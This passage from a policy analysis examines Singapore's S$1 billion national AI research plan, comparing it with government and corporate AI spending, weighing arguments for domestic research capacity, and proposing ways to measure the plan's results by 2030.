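These figures are rough because each government defines AI spending differently. UKRI plans to deliver up to £250 million of cloud computing under its AI strategy, and the British figure may include some of it. UKRI and Singapore also both spend money on AI under other headings. Counting all AI-linked research would double Singapore's figure, if the National Research Foundation's estimate is right. Still, Singapore clearly spends more for its size than Britain does, and about as much per person as South Korea.

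Canada and Switzerland are harder to put in the table. Canada promised C$2.4 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, but C$2 billion of that was for computing. The 2021 renewal of its national AI strategy included only about C$210 million for academic research and talent, over up to ten years. Switzerland funds much of its AI research through its universities' ordinary budgets. In September 2025, two of these universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter language model they had trained from scratch. A small country can therefore build a respectable general model with public money, though Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models when it came out.

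Spending per person measures a country's effort, but total spending matters more for what its researchers can do. An experiment that needs 500 processors for a month costs about as much in Singapore as in Britain, but Britain's research budget is more than twice as large. Singapore can therefore match bigger countries in only a few subjects.

### What companies spend

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about US$91 billion on capital investment in 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. At that rate it spends Singapore's five-year sum in about three days. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than US$20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and has grown since. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) put Anthropic's value at US$900 billion in June. Selling 0.1% of its shares at that price would raise more than the NAIRD Plan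 will cost.

Companies also invest far more than S$1 billion within Singapore. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, plans to invest a total of S$23.5 billion, about half of which it had spent by 2023, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7.0 billion. Most of this money is for data centres and cloud services that the companies will sell, so it is a poor measure of research. But it shows that the S$1 billion will have little direct effect on the size of Singapore's AI industry.

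Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than US$1 billion each by 2027, which is more than Singapore's whole S$1 billion plan.

Singapore could probably afford to build one good general model, but it could not afford to keep replacing that model as the leaders improved while also paying for research centres, applied projects and scholarships. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which came close to the best models of late 2024, cost only US$5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of thousands of chips, so it understates the full cost of developing the model. Other developers also overtook V3 within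 months.

The comparison with companies therefore rules out a Singaporean model that leads the world, but the government has not set that aim. The comparison is little guide to the value of smaller research projects, such as the university work on FlashAttention and PagedAttention.

### Does a small country need its own AI researchers?

Supporters of public research argue that a country needs people who understand AI well enough to judge and adapt foreign systems. This argument became more urgent in June 2026. According to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026), the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended both models for everyone.

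Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a computer scientist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, responded in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026) that "access is not the same as control". He wants banks, hospitals and public agencies to design services that can switch to another model, perhaps with fewer features, if a foreign supplier withdraws, but he does not want Singapore to build every kind of model itself. He would also judge each partnership with a foreign company partly by the skills and tools it leaves behind.

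The government was less worried about losing access to the most advanced models. Kenneth Tiong, a Workers' Party member of parliament, asked whether Singapore needed continued access to them. MDDI (2026) answered that they help with specific uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, which are "a small proportion of AI demand". It planned to keep access to several suppliers. On this view, Singapore can get much of its security by signing more contracts, without paying for more research.

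However, several contracts are only useful if somebody knows which model can replace which. A hospital that has to change models overnight needs to know whether the new one reads Malay notes correctly, and it won't learn that from the supplier's advertising. Economists call the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries absorptive capacity. In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (2004), Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen studied industries in 12 wealthy countries and found that those that did more research both innovated more and caught up faster with the most productive country.

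This supports the general argument, but it doesn't show how much public AI research Singapore needs. The study examined whole industries, in which companies did much of the research, and its data came from long before modern AI. An engineer at a bank can also compare two models without having published a paper. Researchers are needed most for harder tasks, such as finding out why a model fails in Tamil, retraining it, or checking whether its safety features still work afterwards.

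Research would not restore access to a blocked model either. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026) argues for home-grown British AI by warning that if a country rents AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". Hazell has an interest in the argument because he works for the centre that runs one of Britain's public AI supercomputers, but he accepts that Britain can't outspend Silicon Valley. Singapore's SEA-LION also depends on foreign models. Nobody can switch off a copy that AI Singapore has already downloaded, but NVIDIA or Google could stop publishing new models. Singapore would then have engineers who could maintain and improve the old ones, which would be useful but far from independence.

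### Can public researchers work on what companies neglect?

Companies choose research they expect to profit from. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that AI papers involving companies covered a narrower range of subjects than academic papers. Companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less research on health applications and the social effects of AI. Public funders can support some of the research that companies neglect, as Singapore's have begun to do with regional languages and tropical cooling.

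Critics reply that universities no longer have the equipment for serious AI research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Professors who want to study how the most capable models behave usually have to ask a company for access.

But many questions don't require the largest models. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues tested what academics could train with the machines they had. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had originally taken 64 processors three days to train. Khandelwal's team showed that, with better software settings, four processors could do the same training in 18 days. This is slow but practical for a doctoral student, and Singapore's new supercomputer has 1,536 processors that are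 more powerful than these.

The bigger danger may be the funders' preference for useful results. If every project needs an industrial partner, public researchers will move towards questions that companies would have paid to study anyway. The research centres' long-term purpose should protect them somewhat, but the applied part of the plan is at greater risk.

### Who benefits from the results?

Public research can have benefits well beyond the laboratory that gets the grant. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat found in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) that each additional US$10 million of public funding for American medical research led companies to produce 2.7 more patents. More than half of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a funder who counted only patents on the original disease would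 have missed most of the benefit.

The United States has a huge drug industry that can use its research. A small country pays the whole cost of an open discovery, but most of the companies that can exploit it are abroad. Tiong (2026), in *Building an R&D ecosystem that captures value (Budget 2026)*, gives the example of the Hongmeiren mandarin, which comes from Xiangshan in China, although a public research station in Japan spent fifteen years developing the variety.

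In the same debate, Tiong said Singapore had committed about S$125 billion to research since 1991, and that this had produced only one billion-dollar stock market listing, the biotechnology firm Mirxes in 2025. He also named four drug companies that had left or cut back in Singapore between 2010 and 2016, including Pfizer and Novartis. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called this "rather one-sided", according to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong questions R&D returns; PM Wong defends Temasek mandate in Parliament* (2026). Wong said the government also tracks jobs, incomes, companies' research spending, benefits to local firms, and scientific publications. He agreed that the system can be too cautious and could capture more value.

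Tiong's total is a little unfair because it includes the S$37 billion for RIE2030, which had not begun when he spoke. Without it, the total is about S$88 billion. A count of large listings also misses companies like Advanced Micro Foundry, a chip maker that A*STAR spun off in 2017. But its sale to the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries in 2025 supports Tiong in another way, since a foreign company now owns it.

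Singapore's public research institutions earn little from licensing their discoveries. According to the National Research Foundation, their licensing revenue rose from S$12.6 million in 2018 to S$24.2 million in 2022, then fell to S$18.6 million in 2023. The 2023 revenue equalled about 39 cents for every S$100 of public research spending, which was about S$4.8 billion that year. The foundation acknowledges that Singapore's universities earn far less than Harvard, MIT or Stanford, and says this is because Boston and San Francisco have many more investors and companies looking for university inventions.

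Companies' own research spending is a more favourable sign. It grew from S$5.5 billion in 2018 to S$9.0 billion in 2023, and research jobs in industry rose from 24,466 to 32,509. Foreign companies spent S$7.2 billion of the 2023 total, and local companies spent S$1.7 billion, up from S$1.4 billion in 2018. The drug companies' departures did not stop foreign companies from doing more research in Singapore, but local firms still have limited means to turn a published method into a product. Projects with firms such as Sunningdale Tech are therefore more valuable to the AI plan than their modest savings suggest, if the firms learn to do the next project themselves.

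#### When trained people leave

Research also trains people, many of whom leave the public sector. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI PhD graduates in North America who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

In Singapore, this is partly what the government wants from AI Singapore's fellowships and apprenticeships. Tiong has asked for proof that employers want the apprentices. Because the programme advertised a placement rate of over 90%, he asked how many apprentices AI Singapore or its affiliates had hired. The ministry replied in writing that AI Singapore had hired 15% (MDDI, 2026), so most went to other employers.

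The loss of professors is more serious, because each one would have taught many students. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after American universities lost AI professors to companies between 2004 and 2018, students from those universities created fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Singapore gains if the new centres train fifty PhD graduates who join local companies, but if Google hires the centres' directors, the damage could last for years, even if they stay in the country.

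### What if AI does the research?

The plan's budget is based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from people, who take years to train. AI systems now write much of the code in AI research and run a growing share of the experiments. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2031, when AI may be able to do much of today's junior research work. If so, the money might do more good spent on computing time and access to models than on scholarships.

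Capable AI assistants could favour a small country like Singapore. A shortage of skilled people has always limited it, and a team of five with these assistants may soon do work that used to take thirty. People still have to choose the questions, notice when a result is wrong and run the physical experiments, for example in the materials laboratories. Researchers who have done the work themselves are likely to be better at this.

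But the teams would need the best models, and MDDI said access to them helps with uses including "advanced research". An American order like the one in June could then slow Singapore's laboratories as well as its chatbots. The small share of demand that the ministry mentioned might include much of what the NAIRD Plan pays for. This is a good reason to keep the plan's budget flexible and to plan for laboratories that can fall back on open models.

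### How the government describes success

In her January speech, Teo asked what success would look like and answered that good outcomes would come from a lively, varied and close-knit research community. She cited the 40 events of Singapore AI Research Week and the 150 events that Lorong AI, a government-backed meeting place for people who work on AI, had held the year before, with over 4,000 participants. Such a community probably helps research, since people who meet regularly find it easier to start joint projects. But attendance can rise without the research improving, and Teo set no measurable target for the plan.

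He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked which indicators the government used to assess its language model programme. MDDI (2026) replied that scientists and engineers had learned to build and adapt models, and named two users, GoTo and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, but gave no measurements. When Lee Hong Chuang, another member, asked whether the ministry would judge its AI strategy by productivity instead of adoption, MDDI (2026) said that the government tracks the effect on productivity at the national level.

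In August the lawyer Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee made a similar complaint about the whole AI strategy, in The Straits Times' *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026). They argued that pilot projects show effort but not economic value, and that the government should ask whether companies and agencies work differently. This is a fair way to judge the applied research. The fundamental research may take ten years to affect any company, so judging it this way would be a mistake and might push the centres towards quick projects.

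### What the national indicators measure

The National Research Foundation published a set of indicators when RIE2025 ended. They cover all research, not only AI.

| Indicator | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers per 1,000 people in the labour force | 10.7 (2018) | 12.8 (2023) |
| People on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers | 81 (2020) | 86 (2025) |
| Citations compared with the world average | 1.76 times (2020) | 1.77 times (2025) |
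| Share of papers among the world's 10% most cited | About 20% (2020) | 20.2% (2025) |

The number of researchers measures what Singapore puts into research, not what the research produces. It also includes people in industry, so a new semiconductor laboratory raises it just as a new university centre does. The highly cited list covers very few people, and a university can raise its total by hiring someone who did the cited work in another country.

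The citation figure compares each paper with others of the same age, type and field, which is fairer than a simple count, but one highly cited paper can still raise it a lot. If nine papers get exactly the average number of citations and a tenth gets 8.7 times the average, the figure for all ten is 1.77. The share of papers in the top 10% is less sensitive to one famous paper, and it has also hardly changed. Singapore's research was already very good in 2020, and on these measures it stayed very good while the budget grew.

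Singapore's AI research does better than its research as a whole. The country ranked first or second in the world for citations per AI paper between 2020 and 2025. The foundation does not say how many of those papers had foreign co-authors, whose own readers and reputations can increase citations.

Start-up results are mixed. The foundation lists seven start-ups that went public between 2021 and 2026, most of them abroad. Start-ups based on advanced research raised at least US$1 billion in each of the last four years, but the number of deals fell to 91 in 2025. High interest rates explain some of that fall, as they do in other countries.

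#### The Global AI Index and conference papers

In 2025 Singapore came third in the Global AI Index, both overall and for research. The British news company Tortoise Media compiles the index, which compares countries' investment, innovation and use of AI. According to the Singapore Government, the research score covers the amount and quality of published work, new methods and model designs, and the strength of universities. The 2025 ranking came out before the plan's launch, so it doesn't reflect any effect of the new money. Singapore also has little room to rise, because it was already third overall in 2023 and 2024, behind the United States and China, and a budget of this size will not move it past either.

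Papers at the main AI conferences are closer to what the plan pays for. Teo said that Singapore's universities have a "commendable share" of them, but didn't give the number. The share would depend heavily on how papers are counted. If one author works in Singapore and three work at Stanford, the paper can count as a whole paper for Singapore or as a quarter of one. A share is more informative than a total, because the conferences have grown greatly and almost every country now publishes more. Even a rising share could come from company laboratories, or from professors who moved to Singapore with their work half finished.

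None of these measures can isolate the effect of the S$1 billion. The foundation writes that its results also reflect earlier research plans and other government policies. Its August 2026 report used 2023 data on researchers and company spending, so a similar report in 2030 might have these data only up to 2027, about halfway through the plan.

### What would allow a fair judgement by 2030

The government could start by publishing a yearly statement of how much went to fundamental research, applied research, talent and each new centre. That would be enough to show whether long-term work was losing out. MDDI does not disclose how the S$1 billion is divided, so that it can stay flexible. UKRI also wants flexibility, but it publishes its AI budget year by year and warns that the figures are a guide and may change.

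Applied projects need to be checked later than they are now. The funder could report whether anyone was still using each system two years after the grant ended, what it had saved, and what it had cost to build and run. This would be much more informative than a count of completed projects. The funder could also report where doctoral fellows, apprentices and centre staff work three and five years later, including those who went abroad.

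The fundamental research is the hardest part to judge. A panel of foreign scientists with no grants from Singapore could read each centre's best few papers and assess whether other groups had built on them. The government would have to choose the panel's questions before the results came in, because otherwise it could pick the measures on which the centres had done well.

The best way to find out what the money itself changed is to compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be about equally good, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for American medical grants worth about US$1.7 million each, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). The winners published only about one more paper over five years, an increase of 7%, partly because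 many of the losers found money elsewhere. A simple comparison of all winners with all losers would have made the grants look much more effective.

AI Singapore already has the scores from its grant competitions, and the National Research Foundation has the scores for its fellowships. Each competition is small, so the two organisations would have to combine several, and even then they could detect only a large effect. They would also have to start following the unsuccessful applicants now, because many will have changed jobs or left the country by 2030.
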